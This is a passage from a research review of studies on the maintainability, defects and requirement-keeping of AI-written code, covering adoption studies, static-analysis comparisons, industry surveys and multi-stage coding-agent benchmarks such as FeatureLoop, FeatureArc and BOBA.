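### Projects before and after they adopt AI tools

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file, and most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025. A statistical model predicted how each project would have developed without Cursor, based on the project's earlier history and on 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted it. The estimated effect is the difference between this prediction and what happened.

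*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies the same method to agents that submit their own pull requests. It covers 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI editor use and 167 that had already used an AI editor. The table gives the average percentage change after adoption in both studies, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

| Measure | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
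|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 3 | 36* | 4 |
| Lines added | 29* | 77* | 1 |
| Static-analysis warnings | 30* | 18* | 17 |
| Complexity | 42* | 35* | 35* |
| Duplicated share of the code | 7 | 8 | −7 |

Cursor sped up projects only briefly. Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month and returned to normal after two months, while warnings and complexity stayed high. Agents sped up projects for longer, but only those that had not used an AI editor before. Neither study found a significant change in duplication.

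The last column is weaker evidence than the other two. It relies on only 92 comparison projects, and the adopters' complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before their first agent pull request, which the agents can't have caused. Agarwal and colleagues consider such differences isolated and don't think they invalidate the method, but part of the 35 percent may reflect the kind of project that adopts agents after an AI editor.

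Several checks support the results He and colleagues report for Cursor. The rise in warnings and complexity was larger in projects where Cursor users made at least 80 percent of the commits, as one would expect if the tool were responsible. The rise also appeared in projects that stayed very active. Many of the comparison projects may have used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adopting Cursor compared with ordinary practice at the time, not with using no AI.

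### Worse code, or just more of it?

These studies measure total warnings and complexity across a whole codebase, so both tend to rise as a project grows, even if the new code is no worse than the old.

To separate the two explanations, He and colleagues fitted a second model that held the size and pace of each project constant. Cursor then had no significant effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by 9 percent. The second model also controls for the previous month's complexity, which leaves out what had already built up, so the 9 percent is not directly comparable with the 42 percent in the table. He and colleagues conclude that Cursor adds warnings mainly by making projects grow faster, and that the code written with it is also inherently more complex.

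More code still means more to maintain. The extra upkeep may be worthwhile if the code provides features that users asked for, but it brings no benefit if the code repeats what the project already had, like much of delivery A.

The researchers also estimated whether complexity slows later work. In their model, the number of lines added in the following month is proportional to complexity raised to the power −0.718, with other factors held constant. This gives:

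- If complexity doubles, 2^(−0.718) = 0.61, so developers add 39 percent fewer lines.
- If it rises by 42 percent, as it did after Cursor adoption, 1.42^(−0.718) = 0.78, so they add 22 percent fewer.

The paper reports that development speed falls by 64.5 percent when code complexity doubles, but that figure is 2^0.718 − 1, the increase in speed if complexity halved. The correct figure is a fall of about 39 percent. This is still substantial, but too small to explain why Cursor's speed gain disappeared, because under the same model complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain. The paper suggests that many developers may have become frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects did keep some of the extra speed in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration.

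This slowdown is also measured in lines of code, so part of it may just be more concise code.

### What happens to the flaws in AI commits

Studies of adoption can't show which lines an AI system wrote. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) instead searched GitHub for individual commits with explicit signs of AI authorship, such as an agent's account name, an AI tool's email address, or a line naming the tool as co-author. They found 302,579 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin in 6,299 projects. Each project had at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

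For each commit, the researchers ran static-analysis tools on the versions of the changed Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files from before and after the commit, excluding tests and documentation. An issue counted as introduced if it was new and appeared on a line the commit had changed. It counted as fixed if it was present before the commit and gone afterwards. The researchers then checked whether each introduced issue was still in the project's latest version.

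The study tracked three types of issue. Code smells are patterns that make code harder to understand or change, such as unused variables or error handling that hides every error. Correctness issues can make a program fail, such as a reference to a variable that doesn't exist. Security issues are unsafe patterns, whether or not an attacker could exploit them yet.

| Type | Introduced by AI commits | Share of all introduced issues | Compared with issues fixed by AI commits |
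|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | Slightly fewer (439,817 fixed) |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | More |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | About 1.5 times as many |

AI commits removed 7,069 more code smells than they added. That difference is less than 2 percent of the number they added, so additions and removals were about even. Deleting flawed code also counts as fixing its issues, which makes the comparison somewhat favorable to the AI tools. The commits left the projects with more correctness issues and more security issues than before.

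Only 9.1 percent of the commits introduced any issues, and those that did introduced 17.5 on average. Correctness issues appeared in about one commit in 180. The share of commits that introduced at least one issue ranged from 7.5 percent for GitHub Copilot to 14.8 percent for Gemini, but people may use the tools for different work, so this isn't a ranking of the tools' ability.

The researchers could track 464,900 issues, of which 22.7 percent were still present in the latest version. Some of the others disappeared quickly. In one project, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. Devin's reference to an undefined variable lasted 42 days in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages.

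Older issues were about as likely to remain as recent ones. Of the issues more than nine months old, 22.8 percent were still present, compared with 21.3 percent of those less than three months old. If projects steadily cleared their old issues, the share for older issues should be much lower. Projects may instead remove most issues early and leave the rest alone, although the older commits came from earlier versions of the tools, which could also affect the comparison.

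Liu and colleagues checked their method by hand. In a sample of 99 issues, 14 percent were false alarms, and the method misjudged whether an issue was still present about 15 percent of the time, so the 22.7 percent figure is approximate. A greater limitation is that the study has no human comparison group. It shows that flaws in AI commits can last for months, but flaws in human commits may last just as long. The study also did not measure how much work the flaws caused.

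### AI and human code in the same projects

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used human code as a comparison group in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They found AI code by searching GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and working out which function or file each comment referred to. They matched 36,855 pieces of AI code, mostly functions, and 7,471 whole files with human code of similar length, from the same project and in the same programming language, that dated from before the project's first known use of AI.

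The two kinds of code were very similar. Many of the 77 measures showed statistically significant differences, which is common in such a large sample, but nearly all the differences in structure and complexity were tiny. Duplicates made up 14 percent of the lines in AI code, compared with 28 percent in human code. AI code also triggered fewer static-analysis warnings per thousand lines and had more comments.

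These results are more favourable than those of laboratory studies. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, describes a laboratory study in which four early models wrote Java code with more code smells than professional solutions, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the task. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers in real projects revise the AI's suggestions to fit the surrounding code before committing them. If so, AI-assisted code can be easy to maintain partly because developers have revised it.

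After seven days, the two groups differed little, but over 30 and 90 days the files with AI code received more edits, from more people, and took longer to settle. A few commits with repeated edits accounted for most of the difference.

The choice of human code may partly explain this. The human code, unlike the AI code, came only from periods when the project's size was stable. This restriction was meant to avoid comparing AI code with a project's immature early work, but files from a stable period are likely to need fewer edits, whoever wrote them.

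Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, compared agents and humans over the same period, June to August 2025. From a collection of about 112,000 pull requests, they took 1,560 commits by each of five agents and 1,560 by humans, all from merged pull requests. They checked what had happened to the added lines after three days, one week and three weeks.

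Every agent's code survived less well than human code. Nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines after three days, and the share was lower for each agent. But the effect was small. In random pairs of one human commit and one agent commit, the human commit survives better only 5 to 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit does.

Larger changes are also less likely to survive intact. Suppose each line has a 99.5 percent chance of remaining unchanged. A change of 60 lines, the median for human pull requests in the study, then has a 0.995^60 = 0.74 probability of surviving intact. For 376 lines, the median for Claude Code, the probability is 0.15, even though each line is equally stable. Size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's Codex made changes about as large as humans did and its code still survived less often.

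Popescu and colleagues did not analyse why people rewrote the code. The study used the first commit with real changes in each pull request, made before review, so some of the rework may be corrections that reviewers asked for. Making those corrections requires work, but it happens before the code joins the project.

### GitClear's figures on copied code

The most widely quoted figures on duplication come from GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing developers' work. Its *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarises a report on 211 million lines of code. Between 2021 and 2025, copied code rose from 8 to 18 percent of changes. Moved or refactored code, which developers reorganise without changing what it does, fell from 25 to less than 10 percent.

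In 2026, GitClear and GitKraken analysed 623 million code changes made since 2023. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, code duplication was 81 percent higher than before AI and developers reused existing code much less. AI had assisted with a quarter of all commits. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that AI creates a new package whenever somebody wants something.

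These trends cover a lot of code, but they don't show that AI caused the change. They compare different years, and companies may have changed their staff, products and deadlines over the same period. LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), a set of slides based on GitClear's data, takes its yearly figures for AI use from developer surveys, which can't show whether the people who used AI also wrote the duplicated code.

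AI-assisted commits would need more than four times the old level of duplication to account for the whole 81 percent rise. This assumes that all commits are the same size and that the three quarters made without AI have as much duplication as before (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.24 = 1.81). Larger AI commits could account for part of the rise, but human habits may also have changed. Mao and colleagues found less duplication in AI code than in human code, and neither adoption study found a significant increase. GitClear's figures are therefore better evidence that duplication is rising than that AI is the main cause.

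The fall in refactoring is also hard to interpret because refactoring is measured as a share of all changed lines. If a team changes 1,000 lines in a month and 250 of them are refactoring, the share is 25 percent. If it changes 2,500 lines in a later month and still refactors 250, the share falls to 10 percent, although the team does as much refactoring as before. The team may now need more refactoring, however, because it has more new code.

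In January 2026 research, GitClear also compared developers by how much they use AI. Heavy users produced 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as non-users and 9 times as much churn, so their ratio of churn to lasting code was between slightly lower than non-users' and about twice as high. GitClear's *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* warns that early adopters are often senior engineers or work at start-ups. The differences may therefore be due as much to the developers as to their tools.

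### Upkeep is not requirement fulfilment

Most of these studies use a project's history, which records every change to the code but rarely everything the users asked for. Only about 8 percent of the human pull requests that Popescu and colleagues collected were linked to an issue, compared with about half of Copilot's and few of Codex's or Devin's. Even a linked issue may leave out some of the requirements, as in many SWE-bench tasks.

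Without the requirements, researchers can't tell whether a later edit repaired a mistake or met a new request. If nobody notices the missing branch check in delivery A, the code could stay unchanged for a year and count as stable. If the accountant asks for another column the day after delivery B, the edit counts as churn, even though B met every requirement. Static analysis has a similar limitation, because a feature an agent never built produces no warnings.

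Borg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving everyone the same task and counting only programs that passed the acceptance tests. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a much larger study that will also compare solutions to the same tasks, drawing on up to 628,000 resolved issues from 450 mature open-source projects. The paper is a registered report, which sets out a study's design before there are any results.

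For each issue, the researchers will restore the project to its state before the fix and give an agent the issue and the code, but not the human solution. They will test GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5, which are all openly available models. They will then compare the agents' fixes with the human ones on 110 measures of maintainability and examine whether technical debt builds up faster over successive releases. They will use only commits from before 2021 to keep AI-written code out of the human group.

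This design compares agents with human developers on the same issues, whereas Liu and colleagues had no human comparison. But the models may have seen the human fixes during training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. The maintainability measures also don't measure whether an agent resolved the issue, so a patch that does too little may look cleaner than a complete one.

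## Does AI-assisted code have more defects?

In automated checks, code from a recent AI model triggers about as many warnings as human code but has more security weaknesses. Surveys and company records link heavier AI use to less stable releases, although they can't show that AI is the cause. None of the large comparisons of human and AI code checks whether the code meets stated requirements.

### What researchers count as a defect

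A defect is a departure from a requirement, such as the missing branch check in delivery A of the shop example. Many studies count something else instead:

- A static-analysis warning may concern something like an unused variable, which rarely breaks a requirement.
- A security weakness may be harmless in a private script and serious on a public website.
- A production failure is a disruption in the running software, such as an outage. An overloaded server can cause one without any defect in the code, and many defects never cause one.

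### Defects per line and defects per feature

Suppose a team delivers 20 features by hand and then uses AI to deliver 20 comparable features in three times as much code.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 20 | 20 |
| Lines of code | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Defects | 100 | 180 |
| Defects per thousand lines | 10 | 6 |
| Defects per feature | 5 | 9 |

Users get the same functionality with 80 percent more defects, even though defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines, falls by 40 percent. Density falls because the extra 20,000 lines add only 80 defects, or 4 per thousand lines. Defect density can help a team decide which files to inspect first, but it is misleading as a measure of code quality when one version needs far more lines than the other to do the same job.

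Company data can also support opposite conclusions, depending on whether bugs are counted per developer or per unit of work. Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, examined two years of records from about 22,000 developers. Bugs per developer rose 54 percent as AI adoption grew, according to Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026). But developers also finished more work.

| Bugs per... | Change |
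|---|---|
| developer | +54% |
| merged pull request | +33% |
| completed task | +15% |
| completed epic | −7% |

Faros reported the 54 percent increase. The other figures are approximate because they come from dividing 1.54 by the growth in each kind of work (for epics, 1.54 / 1.662 = 0.93). Epics are the closest of these units to features, but teams can make their epics smaller, so the 7 percent fall per epic is weak evidence of better quality.

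### Human and AI versions of the same function

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares 507,044 human-written functions in Python and Java with AI versions of the same functions. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) adds 280,518 functions in C.

The human-written functions came from open-source projects on GitHub, and each had a comment describing what it does. AI models wrote versions from these descriptions, and static-analysis tools checked every version. For Python and Java, the OpenAI model was the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and for C it was the small open model gpt-oss-20B. The table gives the percentage of functions with at least one warning or security weakness.

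| | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings, Python | 55 | 39 | 61 | 62 |
| Warnings, Java | 34 | 35 | 70 | 27 |
| Warnings, C | 46 | 42 | 49 | 46 |
| Security weaknesses, Python | 5.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Security weaknesses, Java | 3.0 | 8.2 | 19.6 | 6.1 |
| Security weaknesses, C | 8.9 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 6.7 |

Neither human-written nor AI-generated code consistently had fewer warnings. Qwen did worst in Python and best in Java, so a developer could learn little about any particular model from an average for "AI code".

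Many of the warnings that Cotroneo and colleagues call defects are for code that breaks no requirement. One rule produced 47 percent of the warnings in human Python code. It flags code that uses parts of another component that are internal by convention, which experienced developers often do on purpose. Without that rule, the total for human code falls from about 429,000 to 227,000, much closer to ChatGPT's 185,000.

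The types of warnings differed between human and AI code. In Java, nearly half of the warnings in human code concerned algorithms, mostly because the code was complicated or inefficient. AI code more often had leftover debugging output and function inputs that were never used. In Python, Qwen's code had about 213,000 unused inputs, compared with 27,000 in human code. An unused input can be a defect, as when an export function accepts a month but ignores it and exports every order. It can also be harmless if the function must accept that input to work with other code.

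The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think the models probably left out error handling, input checks and unusual cases. Because of this difference in length, gpt-oss-20B's C code had fewer warnings per function than human code (0.68 versus 0.80) but more per thousand lines (about 47 versus about 30). If the model left out checks that users need, the per-function figure makes its code look better than it is, because missing code triggers no warnings.

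DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing, or code with invalid syntax, for 15.5 percent of the Java functions, compared with 0.1 percent for the human-written versions. The researchers could not test at this scale whether the remaining functions matched their descriptions, and they warn against treating their results as evidence of correctness.

### A newer model and its security weaknesses

Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 of the functions. Its code was 79 to 99 percent as long as the human code, depending on the language, and triggered 933 warnings, compared with 947 for the human code. It was largely free of the shortness and repetitiveness of the older models' code, but still differed from the human code in security. The table shows the percentage of functions with at least one problem of each kind.

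| | Any warning: human | Any warning: Claude | Security weakness: human | Security weakness: Claude | Serious weakness: human | Serious weakness: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0 | 63.0 | 15.5 | 28.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Java | 57.5 | 64.5 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 72.0 | 68.5 | 40.0 | 46.5 | 15.0 | 14.0 |

The security difference is clear in Python and borderline in C, and it could be due to chance in Java. For example, the checks found 26 cases of command injection in Claude's Python code and 8 in the human Python code. This weakness can let text from an attacker reach the operating system as a command.

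These percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary code because the researchers chose functions for which code from at least two of the older models had triggered several warnings of the same kind. This selection may also have put Claude at a disadvantage compared with humans, since AI models may tend to make the same mistakes. Claude received no instructions about security and had no chance to revise its work, so the test measures first drafts. A security tool also can't determine whether an attacker could reach the weak line.

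AI code looked worse in earlier security tests. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot on 89 scenarios built around known high-risk weaknesses, and about 40 percent of the programs it wrote were vulnerable. Because they chose scenarios that targeted these weaknesses, the figure does not estimate how often Copilot's code was vulnerable in everyday programming, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

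AI code isn't always less secure. In the large comparison, human C code had 13,565 serious weaknesses, while the three models' C code had between 5,941 and 11,491. Most of the difference came from buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. Qwen's figures in C are low partly because 16 percent of its C functions were empty or had invalid syntax, so the security tool could not analyse them.

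### DORA's surveys on delivery stability

Google Cloud's DORA research programme surveys software professionals about how their teams deliver software. It calls delivery unstable when many releases need immediate repair or when teams make many unplanned releases to fix problems in production. This measure is closer to what users experience than a count of warnings, but it doesn't identify which requirement failed.

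*AI is writing more code than ever, but is it good enough?* (Mackay, 2026) reports that DORA found in 2024 that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower throughput (how much software teams deliver and how fast) and 7.2 percent lower stability.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which drew on nearly 5,000 responses, found that AI adoption had become associated with higher throughput but was still associated with lower stability. DORA estimated that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability but also better code quality (RedMonk, 2025). These answers may conflict because code can look good to its developer and still fail in production.

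DORA's explanation is that AI increases the number of changes, and teams without strong automated testing and fast feedback can't handle them safely (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he expected throughput to improve before stability because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

The survey provides little evidence about today's coding agents. The journalist Jennifer Riggins notes in Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026) that 61 percent of developers in DORA's 2025 data had never interacted with an AI agent. There is no newer edition because DORA decided not to run its annual survey in 2026 (Circei, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, 2026). DORA did publish a report on AI's return on investment in May 2026. Its main message, according to DevOps Paradox's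 *DOP 365* (2026), is that AI worsens existing problems in organisations with poor engineering practices.

### The October 2026 outage survey

In a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools, 81 percent of engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). More than nine in ten said serious defects, poorly optimised code or faults missed by tests had reached production. Undo questioned 300 senior leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026. All of them worked on complex, mission-critical software.

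These are the leaders' own judgements, and Undo benefits commercially if debugging looks like a growing problem. The 81 percent also doesn't mean that AI code fails more often than human code. If a large company has ten incidents in six months, each with a 20 percent chance of involving AI-written code, the probability that at least one involves it is 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89. Most large companies could therefore report an AI-linked incident even if AI code were as reliable as human code.

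The survey is better evidence of how well engineers understand the code they release. The leaders estimated that 35 percent of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. They also estimated that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Stokel-Walker gives no comparable figures from before AI, so it is unclear how much of this is new.

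### Does AI cause the extra failures?

More changes can cause more failures even if the quality of each change stays the same. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to a company post that Riggins quotes. If one change in 100 caused an incident, incidents would rise from about 25 a day to more than 300. To keep them at 25, the failure rate would have to fall to about one change in 1,200. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports a similar increase at Spotify, which responded by reviewing its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases.

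More changes can't by themselves explain a higher failure rate per change. DORA's respondents reported less stable releases, and Faros found that incidents per merged pull request rose 242.7 percent. Larger changes could explain part of this, since they have more places for a fault, and Claude Code's pull requests were much longer than human ones in the study by Popescu and colleagues. Weaker review could also contribute, since Faros recorded 31.3 percent more pull requests merged without any review.

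The organisations that adopt AI fastest may differ from others in ways that affect failures. A company with tight deadlines might adopt AI quickly and also release software too early. DORA's analysis adjusts for some differences between respondents, but not for pressures the survey didn't measure. Ardan Labs makes the same point about Faros's data, and adds that the incident figure doesn't link incidents to particular pull requests. The evidence on bugs also conflicts, since Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

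Defects are often hard to attribute to a human or an AI, because a developer may edit an agent's draft, or an agent may change a line that a developer wrote. Once AI writes most of a company's code, most failures may involve AI-written code even if it is more reliable than human code.

### When AI finds the defects

Better detection can raise the number of recorded bugs even when the code has fewer defects. Suppose a team's code contains 100 defects and its reviewers find 50. With AI, new code of the same scope contains 90 defects, and human and AI reviewers together find 80. Recorded bugs rise by 60 percent, although the number left for users to discover falls from 50 to 10. This effect could partly explain a rise in bug reports per developer, like the one in Faros's data. An increase in outages is harder to explain this way, because users notice outages without AI.

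There is good evidence that AI-written tests can find faults. Goel and colleagues found that agents' tests caught more planted bugs than the existing tests in the same files did. Finding faults also leads to some repairs, but in an experiment by Wu and colleagues the gain was modest and came with more false acceptances.

### Few studies compare defects with stated requirements

Improta and colleagues studied functions that came with written descriptions, but they could not test the code against those descriptions. DORA, Faros and Undo count failures or bugs without recording which requirement the software broke.

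METR's blind review comes closer to measuring defects, because maintainers recorded when a patch's core functionality was wrong. It found that AI patches often broke stated requirements. But it compared AI's first attempts with human patches that the projects had already merged, so it can't show how often human first drafts break requirements.

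## Do coding agents keep to the requirements as a project grows and changes?

Coding agents do not reliably keep to the requirements as a project grows and changes. In three benchmarks from autumn 2026, agents worked through a series of requests, building on their own earlier code. On average, 28.5 to 64.1 percent of their attempts ended with software that passed every check. Some requirements failed because the agent never met them and then built on the mistake, and others worked until a later change broke them.

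### Three ways to miss a requirement

Suppose the shop's accountant keeps using the monthly export and asks for improvements. A requirement can go unmet in three ways:

- **The user never stated it.** The accountant wants cancelled orders left out but doesn't mention this, and the agent includes them.
- **The agent implements a new requirement wrongly.** The accountant asks for a column with the sales tax, and the agent calculates the tax from the wrong price.
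- **A later change breaks an old requirement.** While adding the tax column, the agent rewrites the code that creates the file, and a comma in a customer's name shifts the columns again.

Only the broken comma handling is requirement drift, where the software stops meeting a requirement that still holds. Drift also differs from requirement change, where the user adds or revises a requirement. If the accountant decides to include cancelled orders in the file after all, the old behaviour should disappear, and a test that still checks for it is out of date.

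A single test at the end can't tell these failures apart, because each leaves the finished software with an unmet requirement. Researchers have to test the software after every change, against the earlier requirements as well as the new ones.

### How FeatureLoop works

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, present FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks from 34 open-source projects. Each task has two to eight stages that add requirements to the same software. One task extends Excalidraw, a drawing program that runs in the browser:

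1. Selecting a shape offers a "Grow" menu.
2. The menu can create a second shape, with an arrow attached to both.
3. The arrow follows when the user drags either shape.
4. The user can turn a shape into another type without losing its text, style or arrows.
5. The user can blur parts of the drawing, and the blur also appears in exported images.
6. A shape can crop the content above it to its own outline.

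A stage counts as passed only if every requirement introduced so far works and the program still does what it did before the task began. As a formula, this is

*C* = *b* × *z*₁ × *z*₂ × ... × *z*ₙ

where *b* is 1 if the original behaviour still works and each *z* is 1 if one group of related requirements passes its tests. A single zero makes the whole result zero. If an agent makes the arrow follow perfectly in stage 3 but breaks the creation of new shapes, it fails the stage.

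Each task starts from at least two public requests to the project. AI agents turned these into a detailed specification. One agent then wrote tests from the specification, and another wrote a reference solution. Neither could see the other's work, so the tests could not copy arbitrary details of the solution, as Pylint's tests did in SWE-bench Verified. The tests for each new requirement had to fail on the reference solution as it stood before that requirement's stage, then pass at that stage and every later one. Human reviewers then ran every stage, inspected trial runs by four models, and accepted 61 of 123 candidate tasks.

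Feng and colleagues ran 12 models on every task under three conditions, for a total of 2,196 runs. The agent received all requirements at once, received them in stages, or received them in stages along with reports of what didn't work. For example, the agent might learn from a report that an arrow stayed in its old position after a drag. Each report described at most two problems, and the agent had at most two repair attempts per stage.

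| How the requirements arrived | Runs that met all of them | Average tokens per run | Tasks no model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 40.3% | 6.9 million | 20 |
| In stages | 51.6% | 12.1 million | 14 |
| In stages, with corrections | 64.1% | 17.8 million | 9 |

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 72.1 percent of the tasks with corrections. Four other models tied at 70.5 percent.

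Of the 733 stages that failed at first, agents fully repaired only 113 (15.4 percent) within two corrections. Nine TypeScript tasks lower this rate considerably, as they account for 354 of the failed stages but only 14 of the repairs. On all other tasks, agents repaired about 26 percent. One fault can also count several times, because a requirement that stays broken makes every later stage fail too.

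The 12.4-point gain from corrections also doesn't directly measure repair, because Feng and colleagues ran each condition separately. In 119 cases, a model failed a task without corrections and passed it when corrections were allowed. In 57 of these, the successful run never needed a correction, so the model must have passed for some other reason, such as chance.

Models with the same final score can reach it in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash both completed 43 tasks. V4 repaired 25 percent of its failed stages, compared with 12 percent for V4.1, but it later lost 16 percent of the requirements it had met, while V4.1 lost 2 percent. A user who checks every change might do well with either model, but V4.1 would be safer for someone who checks only the newest feature.

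Tencent researchers led the study, and the company also develops two of the 12 models tested, neither of which came first. One of the two, Hy4-Preview, wrote the correction messages for all 12 models.

### Why giving all the requirements at once did worst

Agents did worst when they had all the requirements from the start, and the simplest explanation is that they also did less work. They had one session and decided for themselves when to stop, whereas agents given the requirements in stages had a new turn for each stage, and so more chances to inspect the code and notice problems.

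The token counts partly support this. GPT-6 Astra used about five times as many tokens when it received the requirements in stages rather than all at once, and its success rate rose by 9.8 points. But Grok 4.6 gained the same 9.8 points with only 19 percent more tokens, so extra work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Each stage also directs the agent's attention to a few requirements, which may help it avoid overlooking one in a long list.

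A fairer comparison would give the agent all the requirements at once, then as many further turns to check its work as the staged agent gets. FeatureLoop does not test this. Its results therefore support dividing a large job into steps, but not withholding requirements the user already knows.

### FeatureArc and BOBA

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA; Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) also have agents extend their own code, but take the stages from real projects' histories. The table compares the three designs.

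| | FeatureLoop | FeatureArc | BOBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 61 tasks of 2 to 8 stages | 73 tasks of 2 to 10 stages | 280 chains of 20 requests |
| Where the stages come from | Public requests, developed into a longer task | Successive extensions of one feature | Consecutive changes to a project |
| Conversation with the agent | One for the whole task | One for the whole task | A new one for each request |
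| Reports of failures | In one of three conditions | None | None, except in a separate experiment |
| Who checked the specifications | AI reviewers and people | People, with trial runs by several models | Three AI models |

FeatureArc and BOBA had AI models write the specifications with access to the hidden tests. This reduces false rejections, since the specifications describe what the tests check. But the specifications aren't independent of the tests, so a behaviour the developers forgot to test is missing from both.

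To check for unfair tasks, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 tasks, removed seven with defects that trial runs had exposed, and checked the rest by hand. They later examined 60 failures in which the agent's own tests had passed. In 34, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour the agent got wrong. In the other 26, the agent could have worked it out from the specification or the existing code.

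For BOBA, two models first attempted every specification without seeing the tests, and between them they solved 78 percent. Three models from different companies then compared each specification with its tests, and the specification was rewritten until all three accepted the same text. Cuadron and Gupta later removed 14 chains whose tests depended on details of the developers' own code. They have planned a human review but have not reported one, so some unfair requests may remain.

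In FeatureArc, ten agents passed 62.7 percent of first stages but completed only 28.5 percent of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6 percent of first stages and completing 49.3 percent of whole features. In BOBA, ten models on average completed 95 percent of requests taken one at a time and 51 percent of the 20-request chains.

### Do agents get worse, or just have more chances to fail?

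A long series of requests would produce a fall even if the agent were equally reliable throughout, so a fall from 95 to 51 percent does not necessarily mean that the agent got worse. If an agent meets each request with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it meets all 20 with probability 0.95^20 = 0.36.

Cuadron and Gupta also report a stricter measure, under which every request must succeed at its own step and no passing test may later fail. Agents met this standard in 39 percent of attempts on average, close to the calculated 36 percent. The 51 percent figure is higher because it is based only on the final software, and agents sometimes fixed earlier faults by then.

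FeatureArc's results are similar. When an agent had passed every earlier stage, it passed the next one in 66.6 to 77.7 percent of cases, with no downward trend as the feature grew. In both benchmarks, much of the gap between single requests and whole projects therefore comes from ordinary failures accumulating over successive steps.

Small improvements in reliability make a large difference over many requests. Raising the success rate per request from 95 to 98 percent would raise the chance of completing all 20 requests from 36 to 67 percent. The results may therefore already be out of date. FeatureLoop tested models from July to September 2026 and included none from Anthropic. The newest OpenAI model in BOBA is GPT-6.1 Sol, and the only Google model in FeatureArc is Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan tested two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, in December.

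### Building on an undetected mistake

Agents' reliability stays constant only if their earlier work is correct. In FeatureArc, agents implemented the next stage's new behaviour in 70.2 percent of cases after passing a stage, but in only 22.6 percent after failing one. Wang and colleagues traced the failures in later stages and found that errors from earlier stages had wholly or partly caused 72.9 percent of them.

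Some of that difference arises because hard tasks tend to be hard at every stage. Wang and colleagues therefore compared agents on the same stage of the same task, and the gap hardly shrank (72.6 versus 29.0 percent). The agents that failed the earlier stage may still simply have been weaker.

In BOBA, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request twice, once on code containing the agent's undetected mistake and once on the developers' own code from the same point in the project. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the code with the mistake. This gap is smaller than FeatureArc's, but it is better evidence that the mistake itself causes later failures. The effect may really be larger in FeatureArc, because all its stages extend one feature, whereas only about 29 percent of BOBA's requests use something that the request just before them introduced.

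When tests had confirmed that the earlier requests worked, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers' code. The average difference was about one percentage point, so agent-written code wasn't the problem in itself. This fits the trial by Borg and colleagues, in which developers who later worked on AI-assisted code were not significantly slower.

Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Agents in BOBA began every request with no memory of earlier ones, while agents in FeatureArc kept the whole conversation, and mistakes carried over in both. In FeatureArc, success was only 5 to 6 points lower at stages where the agent's program had shortened the conversation to save space.

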